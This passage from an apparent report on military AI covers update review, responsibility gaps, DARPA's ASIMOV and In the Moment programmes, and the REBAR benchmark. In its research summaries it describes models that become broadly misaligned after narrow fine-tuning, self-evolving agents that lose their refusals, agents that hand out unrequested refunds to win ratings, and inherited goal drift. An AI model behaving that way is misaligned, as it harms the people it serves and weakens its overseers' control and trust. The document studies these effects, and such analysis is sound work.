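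Later experiments found large effects in other models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models narrowly fine-tuned in medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27 to 35 per cent of the time. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) started with a small model that gave acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, the model gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time. The rate varied widely across the 44 test questions and was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, so a reviewer who asked mostly about other topics could have missed much of the change.

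These researchers used bad data on purpose, and an armed force presumably wouldn't. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people. Broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. But good data doesn't fully protect a model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training. Filters that look for harmful content can't catch such examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the choice of harmless examples also matters. A model with weaker safety training isn't necessarily malicious, but it may help with requests it used to refuse.

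Developers sometimes want a system's behaviour to change. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) altered a military model so that it would answer far more of the questions that soldiers might legitimately ask. A reviewer would need to test the model's other behaviour as well as the behaviour the developers meant to change.

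Misalignment can sometimes be detected and repaired. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to one pattern of activity inside the model they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In some cases the pattern was detectable before ordinary tests showed a problem. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But a ministry benefits only if somebody checks each new version.

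These results are most relevant to the language models that staff use to screen intelligence or suggest targets. They don't apply directly to the drone, because an image classifier doesn't generate opinions on topics such as robbing banks.

American rules give little help to the people who approve such updates. Many AI programs reach the US military through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules that encourages small, frequent releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) compares how an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme would move through the planning stage. It finds good support for cybersecurity and for building software in separate parts, but weak or missing instructions on training data, when to retrain a model and how to handle declining performance. Some of the missing advice is in supplementary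 documents, which programme offices may interpret differently. One office might treat a retrained classifier as a new system, while another might treat it as a small software fix. The study examined documents, not real programmes, so some offices may do better than their rules require.

### What armed forces update at the front

A drone that adjusted its own classifier during a mission would be harder to review than one that a supplier retrains between missions. No public account seems to show any armed force using a drone that adjusts itself this way. Ukraine instead collects data at the front, retrains models elsewhere and sends out new versions, and it does this often and quickly.

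Ukraine's Zvook network uses acoustic sensors to listen for low-flying drones and missiles. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, according to CSIS, and then upgrades the stations remotely so that all of them can recognise it. Developers of target-recognition software also retrain their models often, because both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that many developers start from free models and retrain them on classified battle data, sometimes for one sector of the front and one type of drone. If a unit moves a model made for one sector to another, the model has to work in new surroundings.

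The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision are in use against enemy targets. One of the ministry's training platforms holds five million labelled battlefield frames, and the ministry keeps adding more. Volunteers and private companies have helped label Ukraine's military footage, following standards that the Avengers team wrote. In March 2026 Ukraine opened constantly updated battlefield data to its allies and companies, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. A labelling decision made in Kyiv could therefore affect another country's weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russian companies that sell to both civilian and military customers also retrain their models continuously.

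Most of these systems make fewer choices than the word "AI" suggests. Small attack drones usually use it for last-mile targeting, in which a pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone keeps heading for it if the radio link fails. The software can tell a tank from a person, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian remained unsolved. The Ukrainian ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on targets. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes an exception, a drone that sends and receives no signals and can find and attack targets by itself. This drone is autonomous, but nothing suggests that it also retrains itself, and a drone can have either ability without the other.

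The best evidence on systems that retrain themselves comes from laboratories. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied language models that invent programming tasks, try to solve them and train on the results. The models became less safe, and checks every ten steps showed a gradual decline. An agent that operated a computer refused harmful instructions before it trained itself but carried them out afterwards. It also stopped avoiding fraudulent websites. Nobody had attacked these systems or given them bad data. *SEABench* (2026) calls this endogenous misalignment, meaning that the updates themselves cause it.

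Hospitals have a similar difficulty with medical software that keeps learning. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls this the update problem. A regulator can either approve only the version it tested or approve a product that will change later. Copies may also diverge from one another. If each of 100 drones learned from its own missions, an army would soon have 100 different classifiers, and testing one wouldn't show how the other 99 behaved.

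### Agents that change without retraining

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a court found that the company's deployed Claude models are static. A static model can still behave differently from one week to the next if its context changes. Shao and colleagues let a programming agent work on ordinary software problems and write itself notes on what had helped. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had the notes and 54.4 per cent with them, although none of its internal numbers had changed.

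The same researchers gave agents a record of past actions and how customers had rated them. In one example, an agent that handled complaints began offering refunds nobody had asked for, because refunds had earned good ratings. In more than 60 per cent of test cases, leading models repeated what had succeeded before, at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. A planning agent in a headquarters might keep a similar record of which recommendations the commander approved. If the commander approved quick strikes and sent back cautious plans, the agent could start suggesting quick strikes without anyone changing a rule.

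*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stick to their instructions in a simulated investment fund. The agents were told to maximise profit, but received messages and news urging them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, recent models almost always kept to the profit goal, while an older one, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from it. The researchers then had newer models take over partway through runs in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the different set-ups. A military headquarters that replaced an old model with a better one but kept the old model's log could have the same problem.

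In another test, the researchers changed the agent's instructions after 15 steps, from maximising profit to reducing emissions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Claude's "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it acts, did much better, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Similarly, if the rules of engagement changed in the middle of a military operation, an agent with a week of messages written under the old rules might go on applying them. However, a simulated investment fund is very different from a war, and all of these models now have successors that may do better.

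There is also evidence that the problem is manageable. In experiments reported in *Drift No More?* (2025), the gap between a model's answers and its original instructions stopped growing after a while, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Staff could repeat the current rules of engagement at each step, or restart the agent every morning with a short handover note. Whoever wrote the note would decide which of the previous day's facts still mattered.

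### The responsibility gap

If a weapon kills the wrong people because of something it learned after its final checks, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally held responsible for what a machine does because they could control it and foresee its behaviour. The more its behaviour depends on what it learns in use, the less its maker or operator can do either. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't fill.

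Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, which Arkin's team tried to answer with its responsibility advisor, rests on a similar argument. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmer may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and couldn't predict everything that an independent system would do.
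- The commander ordered the mission, but the machine chose this target, and the commander didn't control that choice.
- The machine itself can't suffer, so it can't really be punished.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths of people who should have been spared. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape an adult's control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

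A responsibility gap arises only when nobody involved could have foreseen or controlled the harm. This differs from the problem of many hands, which arose in the loss of the Tornado. Several people could have prevented that loss, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them.

### Who chose to use it?

Critics of the argument reply that somebody decided to use the machine. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is to blame because he let it loose. Bellaby takes a similar view of weapons. He distinguishes machines that act autonomously, within limits set by their programming, from machines with autonomy, which could reflect on their instructions and reject them. Only the first kind exists. Learning puts several layers between the programmer and the attack, so these machines seem to decide for themselves. Bellaby thinks this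 makes the people behind them wrongly appear to be protected from blame.

He doesn't find this reassuring. He holds that people remain fully responsible for attacks they can't directly control or reasonably predict, and he considers this a reason not to use these weapons. He has a point, since a rule under which someone is always to blame may be unfair to that person. The dog's owner could have kept it on a lead, but an operator whose drone received an update overnight might not know that anything had changed.

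A related reply is that people can often foresee that a system will be unpredictable. A commander on the supply road can't know which civilian vehicles the classifier will flag, but anyone with the two error rates and the share of hostile vehicles can work out that it will flag about 198 in every 10,000 vehicles. If the commander lets the drone attack everything it flags, the civilian deaths are as predictable as the number of road accidents in a year. If a supplier has changed the model and nobody has measured the new error rates, the commander knows that this information is missing. Using the drone anyway is a gamble with other people's lives, for which the commander can be blamed. The reply is weaker if careful testers measured a low error rate and the true rate turned out to be much higher for reasons that no reasonable test would have found.

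Lawyers often turn to command responsibility. International law can hold commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply directly, but the duty to find out and step in would still be a good model. If the drone's system keeps changing, the commander would have to ask which version is flying and what is different about it, and ground the drone after the first strange result. Still, a commander who was merely careless might escape conviction, because war crimes usually require intent or something close to it.

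Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) and argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless, as some accidents are, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. But they think control can be missing when a machine is riskier than it should be.

This seems close to right for the weapons that armed forces are known to use. People choose when to retrain them and where to send them, so someone could usually have asked the question that would have prevented the harm. A weapon that learned in the field would better support Matthias and Sparrow's argument. But a person would still have had to switch the learning on, and saying "we couldn't have known what it would learn" seems closer to admitting fault than to excusing it.

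### Freezing the model

The simplest remedy is to forbid changes after the review. The version that flies is then the one testers approved, and investigators know which version to examine. Freezing the system rules out learning in the field and unannounced retraining. It doesn't solve the problem of the supply road, and an agent's context still grows unless staff clear it from time to time.

A frozen model can also become more dangerous as the world changes. If Zvook's engineers had frozen their software, its stations might not have recognised new types of drone, and people under the flight path would have had less warning. If an enemy starts carrying rockets in civilian vans, a target classifier that hasn't been updated since might miss them. If the commander responded by lowering the threshold for flagging a target, the classifier would also flag more vans carrying bread. Freezing is probably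 best as the default between reviews, with a known date for the next one.

### Reviewing each update

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US directive on autonomous weapons already requires a system to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The new tests must confirm that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal duty to review new weapons should also apply again if an update or learning in the field changes how a weapon behaves, because the lawyers never saw the system now in use. In their design, a registry records whether a model is fixed or exists in numbered versions, and a system can lose its permission to operate after a learning update that nobody authorised.

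Somebody has to decide which changes count, as with the "material change" in the Pentagon's counter-drone memo. Almost any retraining alters the system's internal numbers, and most of these changes won't matter. Civilian law hasn't settled the question either. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", defined partly as a change not foreseen in the first assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that nobody has yet decided whether gradual drift in a learning system is foreseen in that sense. A civilian assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is stricter and requires a model retrained on new data to meet all the catalogue's training and testing requirements again.

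That rule takes time to follow. Wood and Rebera (2026) warn in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that if developers retrain a model every few weeks or months, a new version may replace it before anyone finishes a full review. Suppose lawyers take the memo's limit of ten days to review each version, and the supplier releases one a week. After 50 days, the supplier has released seven versions and the lawyers have reviewed five. The unit can then fly either an unreviewed version or an older one that may not recognise the enemy's latest drone.

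The tests need a lot of data too. Suppose testers want to know whether an update has made the classifier wrongly flag 3 per cent of civilian vehicles instead of 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they need about 1,400 civilian vehicles. These must all be correctly labelled and typical of the place where the unit will fly, and a week at the front might not provide enough of them.

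Such a test would usually miss smaller changes, which can add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a system which loses 1 per cent of its safety with each update loses about 40 per cent after 50 updates. This is arithmetic, not a measurement, but it also applies to the drone. If each new version wrongly flags a tenth more civilian vehicles than the last, the first update raises the rate from 2 to 2.2 per cent, which looks harmless. After seven updates the rate is almost 4 per cent. Testers who compare each version only with the previous one may approve all seven, so they should also compare it with the version the lawyers originally approved.

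A practical arrangement might have two levels of checks. Every update would go through the same automatic tests, with separate results for civilian and hostile vehicles. A full legal review would follow if the update added a new kind of target, used data from a new source or pushed an error rate outside the range the lawyers had accepted. Somebody would still have to choose that range, but they would choose it before the supplier was waiting for a decision on an update.

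### Fixed limits around the part that learns

Engineers can also let the learning component change and put fixed rules around it, as Arkin's governor and the collision filter on the X-62A do. An area or time limit works equally well with every version of the classifier, because the drone checks it with its navigation system or clock. Retraining also won't affect a rule against attacks near hospitals if the drone finds hospitals on a stored map. But if it recognises them with the retrained camera software, an update can weaken the rule without anyone editing it.

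The drone's own counts could provide another limit. Near the front, the classifier flags about 21 per cent of all vehicles (2,060 in 10,000). On the supply road, it flags about 3 per cent. The unit can see this difference without knowing which vehicles are hostile. A fixed rule could stop all attacks if the share of flagged vehicles moved outside a set range, and require a person to find out why. The rule wouldn't identify the cause, which could be a quieter road, a faulty camera or a bad update. It could also miss two changes that cancel each other out, such as fewer hostile vehicles and more mistakes about civilian ones.

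Such limits restrict how much harm a changed system can do, but they don't restore the trade-off that somebody approved. A drone limited to two attacks per flight can't destroy a whole convoy of refugees, but if it attacks whatever it flags on the supply road, most of its targets will still be civilian vehicles.

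## Can a military choose a system's values openly and test for them?

A limit of two attacks per flight can't restore the trade-off that somebody approved. In many programmes nobody could say what that trade-off was, because people passed on numbers without the reasons for them. A ministry could instead write down its values at the start and derive the numbers from them. It could also test the finished system for those values. DARPA has paid for software that copies the priorities of people an armed force already trusts.

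### From a value to a line in the specification

Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s, mainly for civilian technology. A design team first lists the people its system will affect. Friedman calls the system's users direct stakeholders, such as the operator of the drone watching the road, and everyone else on the list indirect stakeholders, such as the driver of a passing pickup. The team uses methods such as interviews to find out what these people care about, and studies how each technical choice would help or harm those interests. It often revises the list as it learns more.

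In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, who distinguished intended from embodied values, suggested recording the result in three layers: values, norms and design requirements. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens need enough living space, and the design requirement, set by European law, is at least 750 square centimetres for each caged hen. A critic can accept the value and the norm but still argue that 750 square centimetres is too little.

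For the drone, a team might take accountability through the same layers:

- Value: people answer for the attacks they authorise.
- Norm: an investigator who wasn't there can establish what the operator saw, what the software recommended and who set the threshold.
- Requirements: for every attack, the system records the camera image, the score, the classifier's version, the threshold, the name of whoever last changed it and the time of each command. Nobody in the unit can edit the record.

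Physical limits make the requirements hard to meet. A small attack drone destroys its own memory when it hits the target, so it has to send its record before impact. Suppose jamming leaves a radio link that carries 10 kilobits per second. A 200-kilobyte picture would take 160 seconds to send, while a 200-byte line of text would take about a sixth of a second. If an operator is watching, the ground station can save the picture from the screen. If the link has failed and the drone attacks by itself, no picture survives, so the record is least complete for attacks that no person saw. The team may still accept this loss, but it would give its reasons in its document.

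A team can also test whether its requirements satisfy the norm. It could give investigators the records of 20 simulated attacks they hadn't seen and ask them to reconstruct each attack. If they could reconstruct only 12, the drone might fail the norm even if it met every requirement. Records alone wouldn't satisfy the value, because a person still has to answer for what they show. That requires a rule for the armed force, which an engineer can't supply.

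No public account seems to show an armed force taking a weapon through the whole process and comparing it with one designed in the usual way. The main argument for the method is therefore that it records reasons that other people can dispute. The method doesn't settle which value should take priority when two conflict.

### When the stakeholders include the enemy's civilians

The people with most at stake in the drone's threshold may be families in a country the ministry hasn't gone to war with yet. Designers can't easily ask them about a secret weapon, but they could interview refugees, survivors of earlier wars, doctors and aid workers instead. These people might mention things an engineer wouldn't think of. For example, families may flee with bed frames and pipes tied to the roofs of their vans, and these could look like rocket tubes from above. However, a ministry can choose interviewees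 who are likely to agree with it, and no interviewee can consent on behalf of the people under the drone.

Enemy soldiers are affected too, and most of them want the drone not to work. A sensible team would protect the interests that the law protects, such as being able to surrender, without giving enemy soldiers a say in the weapon's range. In doing so, the team would make a large moral decision before the first interview.

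Secrecy makes this harder, because an enemy who knew the threshold, or which objects lower a vehicle's score, could disguise rocket trucks accordingly. One possible compromise, based on Van de Poel's layers, is for the ministry to publish the values and norms, keep the exact requirements secret and let outsiders with security clearance compare the two. An enemy learns very little from a norm about investigators and records. But a published norm can be too vague to constrain anyone. A ministry could claim that a threshold of either 0.99 or 0.90 satisfies "Take great care to protect civilians", though the two reflect very different weights given to a wrongful strike. The cleared outsiders would therefore need the power to reject a threshold, or at least to tell a parliament that it doesn't match the norm.

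### The Pentagon's principles and ASIMOV

A ministry can state its values clearly and still receive a weapon that doesn't serve them. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and has since tried to find out whether anyone can test a weapon against them. In short, they require the following:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
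| Equitable | The organisation takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses and passes tests of safety, security and effectiveness within them |
| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off |

In January 2024 DARPA invited proposals for turning these principles into scores. The programme's name, ASIMOV, refers to the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), contractors would measure the "ethical difficulty" of a situation and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. DARPA chose lethal weapons because it considered them the hardest case.

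The announcement lists factors that should raise ethical difficulty, such as weaker communications, changing rules of engagement, enemy deception and non-combatants near the target, but it gives no formula for it. Each principle would have its own readiness level, modelled on the scale NASA developed in the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is. A weapon might be at level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable". To set these levels, contractors would break each principle into attributes, each attribute into behaviours, and each behaviour into observables that a computer can read from a simulation, such as whether the weapon stayed out of a forbidden zone.

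Testing suits some principles much better than others. DARPA's example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimise bias. A simulated flight can't show that they did, because a careless team might produce an unbiased drone by luck. An assessor would have to read the team's documents and question its members. The principles are largely about how people behave, so testing the machine can cover only part of them.

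DARPA also set targets for the benchmark. By the end of the second year, it should correctly assess 95 per cent of the test situations (coverage) and give the right readiness level 95 per cent of the time (repeatability). A benchmark could reach the first target and still fail on every scenario with a surrendering soldier, if those made up less than 5 per cent of the total. The second target is ambiguous because DARPA defines repeatability as returning the correct level, but its worked example counts how many of 50 similar situations receive the same score. A benchmark could give the same wrong score every time, so checking whether a level is correct requires the right answer from another source.

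### Seven contractors, and what became of the programme

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab's American company, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker leads the University of New South Wales team. In Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), he argues that international debate has stayed general, whereas this work would assess particular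 weapons.

Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab make weapons, and a philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that their involvement sounded like a headline from a satirical newspaper. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, was less surprised. Asked whether it worried him that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he said, "I mean, they do anyway." DARPA planned some safeguards, including an independent government check of the benchmarks and an advisory group on ethics, law and society. Those checks matter more than who writes the first draft, but they would reassure outsiders only if outsiders could see them.

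DARPA said in 2024 that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone. In its original announcement, though, it expected contractors to need its permission before publishing. DARPA planned two 12-month phases, so a contractor that began in October 2024 would have finished around October 2026 if DARPA had funded both. In January 2026, DARPA's web page for the programme, *ASIMOV*, still described only the programme's aims. DARPA doesn't seem to have announced a second phase, a final result or a cancellation since then.

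### A drone takes the test

The closest thing to a published result is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026). They built a benchmark around the same five principles, which they broke down into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables, and tested a simulated drone with it. They don't mention ASIMOV, but this is probably ASIMOV work, because they name DARPA as their funder, several of them work at Kitware, and their terms match those in the announcement.

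The drone had to search an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and mark it as a target. The researchers tested it in 215 set-ups that varied its direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians there were and how close they were. It classified military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. But it did badly at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

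This is useful because a test of accuracy alone would have passed the drone. The drone scored well at recognising civilians, so the problem may have been a missing rule rather than poor recognition. The conditions the researchers mention for marking a target all concern certainty, such as seeing the object from several angles, not who is standing next to it. Finding a missing rule is a modest success for a benchmark of ethics, but the missing limits in the AlphaDogfight simulation show how easily engineers can overlook one.

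The scores are harder to interpret. The researchers rate a set-up's difficulty from 0 to 100 by looking up each factor in a table and taking the lowest rating. In their sample table for spotting vehicles, the factors are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. A drone flying at 500 metres through the heaviest rain and thickest fog in the table, eight hours from noon, gets a difficulty of 10 because its low altitude is rated as easy. The same flight at noon on a clear day would also get 10. The rule is cautious, since a test never scores higher than its easiest factor, but it can give very different tests the same score. This table also measures how hard it is to see, which most people wouldn't call an ethical difficulty.

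Failing a test can also raise an agent's score. In the researchers' worked example, an attribute depends on three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. An agent that achieves all three gets the lowest of these, 30, with 100 per cent confidence. In a second run, it fails the easiest one. The program leaves the failure out of the score, which rises to 50, and cuts the confidence to about 67 per cent. Averaged over both runs, the agent gets 40 with about 83 per cent confidence. If it had passed everything twice, it would have got 30. Diller and colleagues chose this method so that they could track successes and failures separately, and anyone who reads both numbers will notice the failure. A ministry that put only the score in a contract would reward the failure. Counting the failed run as zero would give an average of 15, which seems closer to what a buyer would want to know.

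An overall score can also hide a failure. If all 135 observables counted equally and the drone failed only the one about bystanders, it would still score 99.3 per cent. The problem showed up because the researchers reported that attribute separately.

### A measure of ethics, or of agreement?

Users can adjust REBAR's difficulty tables and pass marks. In the sample table, the drone passes if it detects a vehicle in half of the camera frames that contain one, and a detection counts if the program's confidence score is above 35 per cent. A ministry could instead require detection in 90 per cent of those frames, and the same drone might then fail, but the score can't show which pass mark is right.

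Asaro has a more fundamental objection. He told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative", because people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making bad decisions and learning from them. If he is right, a benchmark of this kind measures how far a machine's behaviour agrees with a standard that some people chose, not ethics. That seems correct but less damaging than it sounds, because a driving test doesn't measure whether somebody is considerate either, yet it keeps some dangerous drivers off the road. Rebecca Crootof, who was a visiting scholar at DARPA, told the magazine that DARPA didn't necessarily believe a computer could capture ethics, but that firmer evidence either way would be useful.

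*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which benchmarks language models, makes a narrower claim. It uses "alignment" to mean only that a model's behaviour avoids the worst violations of accepted norms in a simulated crisis. Counting strikes on hospitals tests this directly, without anyone having to decide whether the model is ethical. A reader who rejects the standard can still use the count.

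Researchers could check whether a score measures anything beyond the benchmark's own standard by showing recordings of test runs to people who didn't help write that standard, such as military lawyers, aid workers and officers from another country. If these people consistently ranked the runs differently from the benchmark, the benchmark would be flawed. They wouldn't all agree with one another, as the experiments on proportionality showed, so the comparison would be most informative in clear cases.

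Suppliers will also train for the test once they know what is in it. A drone could learn to hold fire around the simulator's bystanders, all drawn from one library of digital figures, and still fire near a real child. Open tools make training for the test easier, but they also let critics find faults like the one in the scoring. An examiner could publish the method and keep the final scenarios secret.

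### In the Moment: software that decides like a particular medic

Sometimes there is no agreed standard to test against. Two experienced medics can disagree about which of two wounded soldiers to treat first, and both may have good reasons. DARPA's In the Moment programme starts from cases like this. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as software for this kind of battlefield triage that shares the decision-making attributes of trusted people. The programme also aims to score how closely those attributes match. Trust here means a person's willingness to let the software make difficult decisions, which is different from the software's error rate.

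Researchers give a medic a series of hard cases and use the answers to estimate attributes such as willingness to take risks. They do the same with the software and compare the results. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for sticking to the written protocol, one program scores 0.7 and another scores 0.3. If the alignment score is 1 minus the difference, the first program gets 0.9 and the second gets 0.5.

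DARPA (2023) assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to describe the human decision-makers, and Kitware and Parallax to build the software. Brian Hu and colleagues published one of the first results in 2024, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (whether it matters that a patient is to blame for what happened). They found that written instructions alone could move the choices of language models such as Llama 2, now long out of date, towards a chosen attribute.

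The most important claim is that people trust the matched software more. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that in the first phase, alignment increased both trust and willingness to delegate. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides from the contractor CACI, McVay headlines one finding "Alignment Predicts Trust". The result is plausible, since people tend to trust those who think as they do, but both sources come from companies involved in the work. British military medics took part in trials of the same idea in October 2025.

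But it isn't obviously good. A medic might delegate to a program because it shares the medic's blind spots. A program aligned with the crew of the *Vincennes* might have agreed with them that the airliner was a threat. Researchers should test this by having the matched program sometimes make a clear medical mistake. If people caught fewer of its mistakes than of an unmatched program's, alignment would be making them less safe.

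There are also people whose values a program should not match. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. A program that gave weight to moral desert and copied a medic who treats captured bombers last could score 0.99 for alignment while breaking the law. So the software needs a legal limit that no medic's preferences can change, and it should match a medic's values only when choosing among the options that remain.

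The second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to move on to mass-casualty disasters, but Kitware describes a move into cybersecurity, where attributes can conflict and the goal is to delegate decisions without human supervision. The programme does not cover choosing targets, and its results may not transfer to that task. Medics on both sides of a war can agree that it is better for more patients to survive, and researchers can count the survivors. In targeting, much of the software's decision would depend on whose judgement it copied. Software aligned with the Israeli officers in the experiment on proportionality would presumably be stricter than software aligned with the American ones.

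### Weights without a person

Planning software may have to compare thousands of simulated options, too many for a commander to judge one by one. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that people design the ethical measures beforehand. The software then works out how much each measure should count, and people choose from a short list of options. The proposal assumes that somebody has already found acceptable measures, but for proportionality, finding them is most of the problem.

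The software weights each measure by how much it varies in the simulations. Cost doesn't help you choose between options that all cost the same, and Akay and colleagues say that casualties should likewise count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for ranking options, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to attack at all, because if every plan kills 100 civilians, that is the main thing a commander needs to know. Including "do nothing" among the options would help.

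They tried three formulas on invented data for an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. The first scenario scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. A higher total means the scenario suits the weapon better.

| Basis of the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the variation (entropy) | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
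| Gap between simulation and expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Comparison between the measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.50** | 9.00 |

The ranking flips when the weight on proportionality passes 7/13, or about 0.54. So the choice of formula decides where the weapon seems to belong, and each formula has a problem:

- Entropy is highest when the variation is evenly spread across the scenarios. The first formula therefore favours measures that vary equally everywhere, though Akay and colleagues say these should count for less. Using 1 minus the entropy (on a scale from 0 to 1) would give proportionality about 0.62 and put the second scenario first.
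- The second formula compares the simulation with an expert's estimate of how the variation divides between the scenarios, and gives the most weight to the measure with the biggest gap. The expert never said that proportionality was 13 times as important as force protection. Had the expert's estimate for proportionality matched the simulation exactly, its weight would have been zero.
- The third formula always gives equal weights when there are only two measures, whatever happens in the simulations.

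The method is still useful for finding scenarios that deserve a closer look, which is its main purpose. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important, and they leave the final choice to a commander. But they also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire. For that decision, a weight that somebody chose and signed would be better than one that depends on how spread out the simulations happened to be.

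### Meaningful human command

Commanders can already pass on their priorities without listing every case. They state their intent and trust subordinates to work out the rest, which armies call mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this to machines, as a replacement for meaningful human control. The paper defines that phrase, which comes from the diplomatic debate, as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. Such control needs a working radio link and enough time, and an enemy will try to take away both. Under meaningful human command, the machine would act by itself within the limits of the commander's intent.

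The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for something closer to a patient's written instructions about future medical care. A commander would approve certain well-defined actions in advance for a range of situations. Her version resembles the executable mission plans that Blycha and colleagues designed, and it gives the machine less freedom than the newer version does.

Suppose the intent for the drone is to stop rocket trucks from reaching a ridge before dawn while keeping the road open for people leaving the town. The drone finds a truck on the only bridge. It could attack now, wait until the truck has crossed, or follow it and report. All three might be lawful, but the intent rules out attacking now, because the wreck would block the road. The drone would have to predict this, recognise that it matters more than a quick kill, and choose between the other two options.

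Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines can manage only part of mission command. Drawing on earlier work, they say a machine can't offer mutual trust. They give commander's intent, shared understanding, orders and disciplined initiative a "Yes and No", depending on the context, and only risk acceptance and competence a plain yes. They also quote Australian doctrine, which holds that mission command is impossible without the commander's intent, so the proposal depends most on something machines can do only some of the time. Even the yes for risk acceptance is doubtful, because a machine can calculate a risk to the people on the bridge, but somebody else has to decide whether it's acceptable.

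They also argue that humans are always responsible for the use of such a weapon, because a chain of human decisions leads to it. That is probably right about today's weapons. But an officer who gives a subordinate a vague order can expect questions, whereas a machine that picks one reading without asking leaves the commander responsible for a choice they may not know they made. The system should at least state its interpretation before launch, for example by listing what it would do in ten likely situations, so that the commander can correct it.

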